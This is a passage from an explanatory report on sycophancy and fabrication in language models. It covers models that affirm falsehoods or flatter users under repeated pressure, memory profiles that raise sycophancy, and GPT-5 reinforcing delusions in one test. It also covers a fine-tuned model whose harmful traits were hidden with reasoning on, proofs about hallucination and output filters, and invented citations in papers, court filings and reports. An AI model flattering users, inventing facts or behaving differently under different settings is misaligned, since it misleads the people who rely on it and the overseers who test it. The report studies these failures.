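A study with twice as many turns seems to show the opposite. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona put 100 false statements to seven models, repeating each one 50 times in a single conversation (reported in Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*). The share of responses that affirmed the statements ranged from 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5. All seven models are older than the commercial ones in *SPINE*, so improvements in newer models can't explain the lower rates.

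Much of the difference arises because Rodriguez and colleagues reported the share of responses, while Tang and colleagues reported the share of conversations. GPT-5.6 Terra's 100 factual conversations averaged 14.7 turns, or about 1,470 replies, so its 65 collapses are 65% of conversations but 4.4% of replies. Gemini collapsed in 97% of conversations, which is about 16% of replies.

A rate per response can't be converted into a rate per conversation. GPT-3.5's 12.3% is 615 of 5,000 responses, which could have come from 13 conversations in which the model agreed almost every time or from 100 in which it agreed about six times each. A company that wants to know how many of its users will receive a false confirmation needs the rate per conversation.

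The pressure was also weaker in Rodriguez and colleagues' experiment, where the user repeated one statement without arguing for it. Some of the statements were as obviously false as "Cheese is green". In another experiment, they used 33 increasingly forceful prompts, ending in insults. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 then affirmed falsehoods on 22.2% of turns. That figure is uncertain because the model often replied sarcastically, and the people classifying the replies agreed less about its replies than about any other model's.

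Even plain repetition had some effect. Hedrih reports that GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements the first time it was asked and 18 the fiftieth time. In some conversations it switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so the last answer a user got could depend on when they stopped asking. *SPINE* can't detect this switching because its conversations end at the first collapse.

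### Recovering from an accepted falsehood

A model that has accepted a false claim may return to the right answer later. Rodriguez and colleagues took replies in which a model had affirmed a falsehood and gave them back to that model in a new conversation. Four of the seven models corrected every error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four errors.

Recovery within the same conversation can be much harder. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, gave seven open models multiple-choice questions and had a user repeatedly insist on a particular wrong answer. The user then withdrew the claim, or the experimenter tried another repair. The main measure is

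remaining effect = chance of the wrong answer after the repair − chance of the wrong answer in a clean conversation

When the user simply asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure, that pressure still made a wrong answer 27 percentage points more likely for the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, on the harder of two question sets. A 10% chance of the wrong answer without pressure would become 37%, for example. For the smallest model, the increase was 63 points.

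Shnaidman tested each model on both question sets, giving 14 combinations, and counted how many returned almost exactly to their clean behaviour:

| Repair | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user retracts the claim, a system message discounts it, or the model checks its own answer | 2 to 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the facts of the task replaces the conversation | 12 |
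| The experimenter deletes the pressure entirely | 14 |

Deleting the false claim should restore accuracy in every combination, because it leaves the model with almost the same conversation as one without the claim. Evidence can also help when the claim stays in the conversation. Adding a trusted source raised average accuracy from 37% to 93%, but that source came from the test's own answers, so ordinary retrieval would probably help less.

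Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, found that models vary greatly in how well they recover after accepting a false answer. They used questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, applied up to four rounds of pressure, and saved the conversation when the model first accepted a false answer. Flip rates, which measure only how often a model accepts a false answer, were similar for two small models: 92.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and 95.8% for Llama 3.2 3B. But when asked again in the same conversation, the DeepSeek model gave the right answer in all 62 cases, while Llama did so in only 24 of 300.

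In a controlled comparison of 46 failures, Llama answered 16 questions correctly with the full conversation and 42 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. In a related test, it answered only 23 correctly when the pressure was deleted but its original correct answer was kept, possibly because repeating a question right after a correct answer implies that the answer was wrong.

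Starting a new conversation before an important question is an easy precaution, but it doesn't help every model. Dutta and colleagues also tested six models hosted by outside companies. Together, the models accepted false answers to 87 questions. They later answered 79 of these questions correctly in the same conversation and 75 in a new one. This need not contradict Shnaidman, who used older models and required their probabilities, as well as their final answers, to return to normal.

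### What the assistant remembers about the user

If an assistant has a memory, earlier conversations may still affect a new one. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal disputes based on Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong.

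The models answered with no background, with a student's actual conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. The table shows the sycophancy rate with no background and the estimated increase, in percentage points, from adding the conversations or the profile.

| | No background | Actual conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
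| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Gemini had the lowest rate without background, so a buyer who tested the models without memory would have ranked it first. With a profile, it would have failed to suggest any wrongdoing in roughly three-quarters of its replies. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile mattered more than the personal information. If so, an operator could keep memory and reduce the effect by rewording that instruction.

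These increases are much larger than the 7-point average that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with invented profiles, but the two studies used different questions, models and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points when a long, unrelated conversation about maths, science and coding came between the profile and the question. A test that places the profile directly before the question may therefore overstate its effect later in a conversation.

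Memory can also preserve a correction. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) examined systems that store information from past chats for later use. With one such system, Zep, sycophancy on moral questions was 24.8% when the assistant had supported the user's mistake in the earlier chat and 15.7% when it had criticised the mistake. Sycophancy fell sharply in every system when the user had admitted the mistake. That is a better result than retraction produced in Shnaidman's experiment, perhaps because a stored summary can record that the user was wrong without repeating the whole argument.

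### Different behaviour under the same name

An update can change all of these results. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues studied 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user showed signs of mania, psychosis or conspiratorial thinking. They graded harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and helpful ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help.

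In early October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues tested a version of GPT-5 through OpenAI's developer interface and compared the results with a mid-August test of the same model name. In August, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a similar order of magnitude. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two tests, which makes it less likely that a difference in method caused the reversal. The comparison covers only 14 conversations per test, and the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed.

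The reversal was an improvement, so a company that rejected the model in August would have been relying on an outdated result by October. The next change could just as easily make the model worse. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, explains that a provider can put a new version behind some existing model names. If the provider offers a dated version that stays fixed, a company can avoid that risk by using it until the provider withdraws it.

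A model's behaviour can also depend on how people reach it. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour when they used GPT-4o through the developer interface as when they used it on the ChatGPT website. GPT-5, by contrast, behaved somewhat worse on the website. Most researchers use the developer interface because it is easier to automate, so their results may overstate or understate harmful behaviour in the product that the public uses.

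The length of a test can also affect which model looks better. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less after that, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation continued. A short test would therefore favour GPT-4o, even though suggesting help late in an escalating conversation is probably more useful.

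A test result from before deployment therefore applies to one version of a model, used through one interface, with the memory, settings and conversation lengths that the tester chose. An operator can check how long its users' conversations usually run and test to that length. It can also repeat the test after each update, but it needs to know how much the results vary by chance. Suppose a model gets 10 of 200 questions wrong in March and 16 wrong in June. If errors fell at random, an unchanged model would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Kaplan recommends first testing the same version twice to see how much the results differ when nothing has changed.

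A model's reasoning setting can also hide a change in its behavior. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then measured traits such as its willingness to comply with harmful requests. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, it behaved worse as the harmful share grew. The experiment did not measure fabrication or sycophancy, but the result gives operators a reason to rerun their tests if they turn reasoning off to save money.

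## Can these failures be removed entirely?

Developers can remove fabrication entirely only if they let the model leave some questions unanswered. Logicians proved long before language models existed that no program can answer every question correctly, but a program can avoid inventing answers by declining whenever it can't verify one. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for sycophancy, which persists more because of training, commercial incentives and unclear standards than because of mathematics.

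### A truth that every model misses

The best-known argument that fabrication is permanent comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a language model as a program that returns an answer to every possible question. Each question has exactly one correct answer, and any other answer counts as a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others:

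1. List all the models in some family, including every version that training could produce, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on.
2. List all possible questions in the same way.
3. Choose a correct answer to question 0 that differs from model 0's answer, a correct answer to question 1 that differs from model 1's answer, and so on down the list.

Every model is now wrong about at least one question. A small change to how the correct answers are chosen makes each model wrong about infinitely many. If the correct answer to question 10 has to differ from the answers of models 0 to 10, and the same rule applies to every other question, then model 3 is wrong about every question from 3 onwards. The family can include every existing language model, and more training data or a different design makes no difference.

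This proves that the models would miss some possible truths, but not that the truth about birthdays or case law is among them, because step 3 makes up correct answers solely to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. This is the weakest part of their argument, since the right answer to a real medical question doesn't depend on what a model says.

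The conclusion does hold for some questions that nobody designed to make a model fail. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. A model that must answer yes or no to all such questions will therefore sometimes be wrong. Giving it a code interpreter doesn't help, because the combination is still a program. Other questions would take too long to answer. A complete list of the 100-letter strings of As and Bs has about 10³⁰ entries, so no model could finish writing it.

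A model can make infinitely many errors and still rarely be wrong. Suppose question number *n*, counting from 1, has probability 1/2ⁿ of being asked. A model that is wrong about every question after number 20 makes infinitely many errors, but a user would meet one only about once in a million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough correct training examples can bring the error rate as close to zero as a developer likes, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask.

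Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises questions with their answers and returns a blank for anything new. Their formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples, far more than anyone could collect, even with an alphabet of 27 characters and nearly all questions no longer than 20 characters. They don't offer this as an estimate for real models, because they assume that the correct answers follow no patterns. They argue that when an assistant invents a date, the fault lies in its data or its algorithm, and the diagonal argument doesn't explain it.

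*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) treats text generation as an auction in which a model's components bid their partial beliefs. It proves that four desirable properties can't all hold when those beliefs conflict. But its theorem about transformers, the networks behind today's language models, covers only a simplified version with a single block and assumes a particular way to account for each component's contribution, so it is weak evidence about whether a full-sized assistant must invent facts.

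### The price of never being wrong

A system that always abstains is never wrong, so the more useful question is how much a system can answer if it must never be wrong. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, answers this for formal theories such as arithmetic. The axioms of such a theory prove some statements, refute others, and leave the rest undecided. No program can say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the undecided ones.

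A self-referring sentence shows why. Logicians can construct a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "the system answers no to this sentence". The system has three possible responses:

- If it answers yes, the sentence is false and the axioms refute it, so the system has endorsed a refutable statement.
- If it answers no, the sentence is true and the axioms prove it, so the system has rejected a provable statement.
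- If it abstains, the sentence is false and the axioms refute it, so the system has failed to answer a question that has a definite answer.

The axioms can settle the matter each time because the system responds after finitely many steps, and arithmetic can verify any finite computation. The system can avoid an error only by abstaining, which means withholding an answer that anyone watching it could give. A better system would face the same problem with a sentence about itself.

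A program could instead search for a proof and a refutation at the same time, and it would eventually find whichever exists. But when neither exists, the search never ends, and no general rule can determine when the program should stop and abstain.

The problem disappears in some simpler fields, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can decide whether any statement is true. A particular language model may still get some statements wrong. Imamura also stresses that the theorem concerns the worst case and is not an estimate of how often deployed models invent facts.

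### A closed system that never invents an answer

OpenAI's combination of a calculator and a question-and-answer database, described earlier, is a counterexample to the claim that fabrication is inevitable. The system avoids the problem in Xu and colleagues' argument by never answering a question it can't look up or calculate. It is consistent with Imamura's theorem because it answers only a narrow range of questions.

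The statistical bounds on fabrication don't rule it out either, because they apply to models that are well calibrated as predictors of text, but this system isn't. The bounds also rest on a narrow idea of truth. *Innovation* explains that in this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. Kalai and Vempala note that a model that gives every string some probability will sometimes produce a false one, but perhaps very rarely.

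The closed system is guaranteed only not to invent facts. If the database has the wrong year for a treaty, the system will repeat the mistake. Users must also ask their questions in the expected form. A developer could add a language model to match ordinary wording to the stored questions, but this would bring back a source of error. The model might, for example, match a question about the capital of Georgia, the country, to the entry for the American state.

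Accuracy and fabrication therefore have different limits. OpenAI points out that unanswerable questions will keep accuracy below 100%, but "I don't know" is a correct reply to them. It is also correct when an answer exists but the model can't work it out, as with the contents of a strongly encrypted message.

### When a perfect filter can exist

A company could also let the model write anything and then filter its output. An exact filter would block every output that the company's policy forbids and pass every output that it permits. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) assume that the model can produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices. They show that an exact filter then exists only if the policy is decidable, which means that an algorithm can determine, for any text, whether the policy forbids it.

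If there is such an algorithm, the filter can simply run it. To prove the converse, suppose that an exact filter exists and that someone wants to know whether the policy forbids a particular text:

1. Run the model on one combination of prompt and random choices after another until it produces the text. This will eventually happen, because the model can produce any text.
2. Give the filter the text and the prompt that led to it.
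3. Read the verdict. The filter makes no mistakes, so the policy forbids the text if the filter blocks it and permits the text if the filter passes it.

These steps form an algorithm that decides the policy. If no such algorithm exists, the company cannot build an exact filter, whether from a word list or from another language model.

Any filter for an undecidable policy must make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only 500, a programmer could store the corrections in a table, and the filter and table together would decide the policy. So a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

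A simple program can enforce a ban on listed phrases by reading a text once, but no program can perfectly enforce a ban on falsehoods. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can list exactly the true statements of arithmetic. A perfect falsehood filter would make such a list possible, because a program could run every arithmetical statement through the filter and keep the ones that pass.

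Most of the fabrications people complain about are different, because they concern finite sets such as people, court decisions and published papers. A complete table of birth dates, for example, would settle every claim about who was born when, so a policy against false birthdays is decidable, although nobody has such a table.

Amer and colleagues acknowledge limits to their theorem. Real models stop at a maximum length, so the number of possible outputs is finite and an exact filter exists in principle. However, no general method can construct that filter from the length limit, and it might be too slow to use. Amer and colleagues cite a proof by Ball and colleagues, based on cryptographic assumptions, that an efficient filter need not exist even when an exact one does.

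The theorem also doesn't account for how often each text occurs, so it sets no minimum for the average error. For any pattern of use, some finite collection of texts makes up more than 99.9% of outputs. Someone would have to sort that collection correctly into permitted and forbidden texts. A filter could then pass the permitted ones and block everything else. It would let nothing forbidden through and would wrongly block fewer than one output in 1,000.

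A low average offers less protection against people who search for outputs that the filter misses. Suppose one use in 1,000 is such an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss is then at least $5 per use, however well the filter works for everyone else.

For rules about meaning, Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerable error rate under stated conditions instead of demanding that a system never break the rule. A company can also replace an undecidable or impractical rule with one that software can enforce exactly. For example, "no invented cases" could become "no citations missing from this database", though the software would also block genuine cases that the database lacks.

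Whether software can learn to detect fabrication depends on the examples it gets. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove that a detector usually cannot learn to do this from true statements alone. In their setup, the detector sees true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the right verdict about whether the model produces falsehoods.

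Suppose a court numbers its cases from 1 and a model will cite any number. If the numbering stops at 5,000, every higher number is an invention. A detector given only genuine numbers, however many, can't determine whether the numbering has stopped or a higher number is still to come. A single number labelled as false would show that the numbering ends somewhere below it. Karbasi and colleagues prove that with labelled examples of true and false statements, detection is always possible within their framework. But the detector only has to be right from some point onwards, and the proof sets no limit on how long it takes to reach that point.

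### Why no such theorem covers sycophancy

None of these theorems applies directly to sycophancy. Amer and colleagues define a policy as a fixed set of texts, but "You were right to walk out" may be fair to one user and flattery to another. A theorem about sycophancy would also need a precise definition of it, and studies still define it very differently, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out.

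If sycophancy has a fixed definition, it may be possible to remove it by design. Mohsin and colleagues define a non-sycophantic model as one whose answers stay the same with or without pressure and change when the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. A system that receives only the question and the evidence, never the user's opinion, can't respond to pressure, so it meets the definition if it also reads the evidence properly. Such a system is the counterpart of OpenAI's closed system.

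Deleting users' opinions often deletes evidence too. A user who writes "I'm a nurse, and the label on this bottle says 5 mg" is claiming authority but also supplying a useful fact. Keeping only the fact requires software that can distinguish evidence from pressure, and that software will make its own mistakes.

Gaps in a model's abilities also limit how well it can avoid unwarranted agreement. *BrokenMath* (2025), a test of sycophancy in mathematical proofs, found that every model accepted false premises much more often on problems it couldn't solve in their original form, with the increase typically exceeding 20%. When a model can't determine whether a user is wrong, it can still decline to endorse the claim.

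Even a model that never invented facts could be sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a chatbot that states only true facts but chooses which to mention. In each round, the user expresses a view on a yes-or-no question. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.

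An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, so 40% of the facts it mentions support the wrong conclusion. The sycophantic chatbot looks for a fact that supports what the user has just said. When the user's view is false, it finds one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so most of the facts the user hears are misleading, even though all of them are true.

Even when the chatbot could not invent evidence, some of the simulated users became at least 99% confident of the falsehood over 100 rounds, though this happened less often than when it could. Telling the simulated users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly. They updated their beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability, so careless reasoning can't explain the result. Chandra and colleagues chose the probabilities for illustration, and the simulation doesn't estimate how often this happens to real people.

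### Would a company choose to remove it?

The closest result to an impossibility theorem for sycophancy is about companies' incentives. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) consider a company whose assistant is less accurate on a user's topic than advertised. The user already has an expectation about the answer but doesn't know how accurate the assistant is on this topic. The company sets a rule for turning the assistant's estimates into answers, aiming only to make the assistant look as accurate as advertised. They prove that reporting the honest estimate is never the best rule for the company, however users check the answers.

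When users check all answers equally often, the assistant's best rule is to exaggerate. An accurate source relies less on prior expectations, so its answers tend to differ more from what the user expected, and a weaker assistant can imitate it by overstating the difference. In one example, the assistant's honest estimate is 10 units away from the user's expectation. If users check a quarter of all answers, the assistant's best rule is to report an answer 11.9 units away. With the same levels of accuracy, that distance is 18 units if users check nothing and 10.6 if they check everything.

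If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the best rule makes some answers sycophantic. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, the chance of a check rises from zero for a fully expected answer towards a quarter for a very surprising one. The best rule then puts about 85% of answers closer to the user's view than the honest estimate is.

This result is about what is profitable, so a company could still build a truthful assistant for another reason, such as a legal duty. The sycophancy also disappears as the assistant's accuracy on the topic approaches the advertised level. But Cheng and Reshidi point out that the incentive would remain even if developers stopped rewarding agreement in training. Their result is theoretical, and they don't show that any company sets its rules this way.

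Users' preference for flattering advice could also give companies a reason to supply more of it, but so far there is little sign that they are doing so. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. They also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made economic and social decisions, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

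The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may provide about as much validation as users want. Companies would then have little reason to add or remove flattery. The experiment didn't include a less sycophantic chatbot, so it can't show whether users would accept one.

### Permanent, costly or merely unsolved

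Only a narrow set of failures provably can't be removed. A program that must give a definite answer to every question about arithmetic, or about whether other programs stop, will sometimes be wrong. If it is allowed to abstain and never gives a wrong answer, it will leave some answerable questions unanswered. With everyday facts, some information will always be missing. An assistant can't supply a birthday that nobody recorded, but it can decline to answer instead of making one up.

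Fabrication about obscure but recorded facts is hard to remove. Developers can collect more records or train the model to abstain, but a model trained to abstain also withholds some correct answers. It is also hard to train a model to resist pressure, because the training can make it less willing to accept good corrections. No one has proved that either problem is unsolvable, but no developer has shown that either can be solved in a general-purpose assistant.

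Other failures persist even though a remedy exists. Software can catch a citation to a nonexistent paper if a complete index exists, and fabricated citations have become rare in the newest models. When a model correctly answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, there is no mathematical reason for that answer to change when a user objects. Excessive praise is harder to classify because nobody can prove that it is permanent or verify that it is gone until people agree on how much praise the work deserved.

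## What has happened when people relied on the output?

Invented facts have reached scientific journals, court filings and government reports, usually because the people responsible for checking missed them. The problem is best measured in science, because anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. For court filings, there are long lists of incidents but no error rate. The harm from sycophancy is much harder to document, and most of the public record consists of allegations in undecided lawsuits.

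### Invented references in science

Yin and five co-authors checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. They estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends they measured up to August continued to the end of the year.

| | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
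|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The team first looked up each title in an index of academic papers, which matched 95.1% of them. A small language model then set aside references to websites and other non-academic sources and repaired titles that the software had misread. The team searched for the remaining titles on Google Scholar. Some genuine references still had no match, which was also true before chatbots existed, so the team treated the unmatched share up to late 2022 as ordinary error and counted only the rise above it. This method estimates how many references are invented across the whole literature but can't show that any particular reference is invented.

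That baseline matters because software that reads references makes mistakes that look like fabrication. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its first version, which reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. A missing space can make a real identifier look invented, and a fragment of a table can look like a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

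Checking by hand avoids this problem but covers fewer papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and manually verified the suspicious references. They found invented references in about 300 papers (1.7%), which were written by specialists in the technology that produces these errors.

Invented references are spread across many papers, with few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, a reviewer who checks five has a 10% chance of finding it. Authors who cited invented work also tended to be less experienced, and on arXiv they had 62% fewer earlier publications than comparable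 authors.

Moderation and peer review removed only a small share of invented references. Submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected contained more of them on average than those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of all invented references still got through. This is not surprising, because moderators aren't asked to check reference lists. Journals have less of an excuse for missing them. Yin and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there after peer review and editing. The most influential tenth of journals did better, but across most of the range a journal's standing made little difference.

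Some invented papers now have entries on Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so a quick search may seem to confirm that they exist. The audit probably missed some of these, since it accepted any title that several papers had already cited. It also didn't check for real papers cited in support of claims they don't make, which the team believes is a more common problem.

### Why the count rose while models improved

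The newest models seldom invent citations, as Queen and Zou found, but the audit's data ends in August 2025, so none of its papers could have been written with a 2026 model. Authors drafted many of them months before publication, often with whatever free or cheap assistant they had at the time.

More people were also using the tools, so the number of invented references in print could rise even as the models improved. Suppose authors take one million references from chatbots in a year, 10% are invented, and the authors catch nine out of ten of those. Then 10,000 invented references are published. If authors take five million references the next year from a better model that invents only 4%, and catch the same share, 20,000 are published.

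Older models may not fully explain the invented references. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Yin and colleagues suggest it may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that compile citations automatically, but they can't test this because they don't know which tool each author used. If better models are solving the problem, the share of invented references should fall in papers published from late 2026.

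### Court filings

Courts may already be seeing fewer filings that contain fabricated material. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, maintains a database of decisions about such filings. It had 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) interviewed him in November for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools.

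Part of the fall may disappear, because the figures for recent quarters are likely to keep rising for a while as he finds more cases. According to the legal software company Vaquill, the database had 2,184 cases on 10 October, so it grew by 150 in about six weeks. If the fourth quarter had produced only 117 cases by then, at least 33 of the additions must be from earlier periods.

In November, the newspaper Texas Lawyer reported the same decline in fake citations but suggested that subtler errors may be taking their place. Judges and opposing lawyers are less likely to notice subtler errors, so these are less likely to enter the database.

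The database can't show how often legal AI tools fail, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with them. If 400 bad filings came from 100,000 prepared with AI, the rate would be 0.4%, but if they came from four million, it would be 0.01%. The count of bad filings is also incomplete. *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a filing only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on fabricated material, though it also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It misses fake citations that nobody noticed or that lawyers quietly withdrew. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

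Counts of British cases depend heavily on the definition used. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker, described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). That count includes problems other than fabrication, such as undisclosed AI use.

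People without lawyers account for most of the American cases, according to Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whose analysis of Charlotin's database Willison quoted in October 2025. The news agency AFP found in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that both they and the lawyers who make these mistakes usually use general chatbots. But experienced professionals have made them too. In April 2026, The New York Times reported that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had blamed AI for errors in a court filing.

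In an English case from 2026, the senior prosecutor Ravinder Dhillon cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court on behalf of the Crown Prosecution Service. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes its report. Two judges called her explanation of how she came to rely on the case "unsatisfactory". Lawyers can therefore come across invented cases through an ordinary internet search, without using a chatbot.

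Other filings both invent citations and misstate the law. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge found that a California attorney had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and accounts of what courts had decided in three filings. The judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs, as Law360 reported in *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

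People may not check the output carefully even after a warning. Masnick reported in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, submitted a brief with fake cases and then a corrected brief with more of them.

Courts and legislatures have responded by making the lawyer's duty explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) reports that California has prohibited lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI, though they may still use it for help. These rules make it easier to punish people who fail to check, but they don't help anyone spot the errors.

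### Consulting and government

In 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee for a report that contained invented material. Australia's employment department had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte published a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a GPT-4o tool. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

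That reply doesn't fully resolve the problem. Recommendations can still be sound without a few of their references, but the department had paid for an independent review, and a reader can't tell which conclusions were based on evidence and which were written first and given references later.

In June 2026, Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* that a KPMG publication about AI was full of fabrications. Hale links the discovery to GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and faulty citations. GPTZero also warned that invented citations were becoming more common. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the audit of scientific papers supports the warning for the period up to 2025.

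Outsiders find such errors because these reports are public. A consultant's private advice to a company may contain just as many, and nobody outside would know.

Bot Mutiny, drawing on a report in The Guardian, describes a British police officer who uploaded a transcript of interviews with the mother in an assault case to Microsoft's Copilot. The officer told it to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep and obtain the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but condemned the practice, and the officer was removed from frontline duty. The fault lay mainly in the request, since even a model that never volunteered a false fact could have exaggerated the mother's feelings when told to.

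### Medical notes and advice

Researchers have measured error rates in medicine, but mostly in trials with models that are now old. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in notes that a model had written from consultation transcripts. The clinicians judged 1.47% of the sentences to be fabricated, and 44% of those were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The model also left out 3.45% of the relevant content.

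The team tested 450 notes, averaging about 29 sentences each. If the errors were spread at random, about a third of the notes would contain at least one fabricated sentence, and about one in six would contain a serious one. The rates differed between the set-ups the team tried, so a clinic would need figures for its own tool.

The largest study of a deployed advice tool is more encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. Clinicians recorded their findings and decisions as usual, and a tool built on GPT-4o commented when it detected a possible problem. In the visits that doctors later reviewed, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who felt better afterwards showed no statistically significant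 difference. OpenAI helped run the study. The study measured the clinicians' errors, so it doesn't give an error rate for the tool's comments.

### What the states allege about sycophancy

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states have the same lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical, so the eight suits are not eight independent investigations. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it falsely described ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable.

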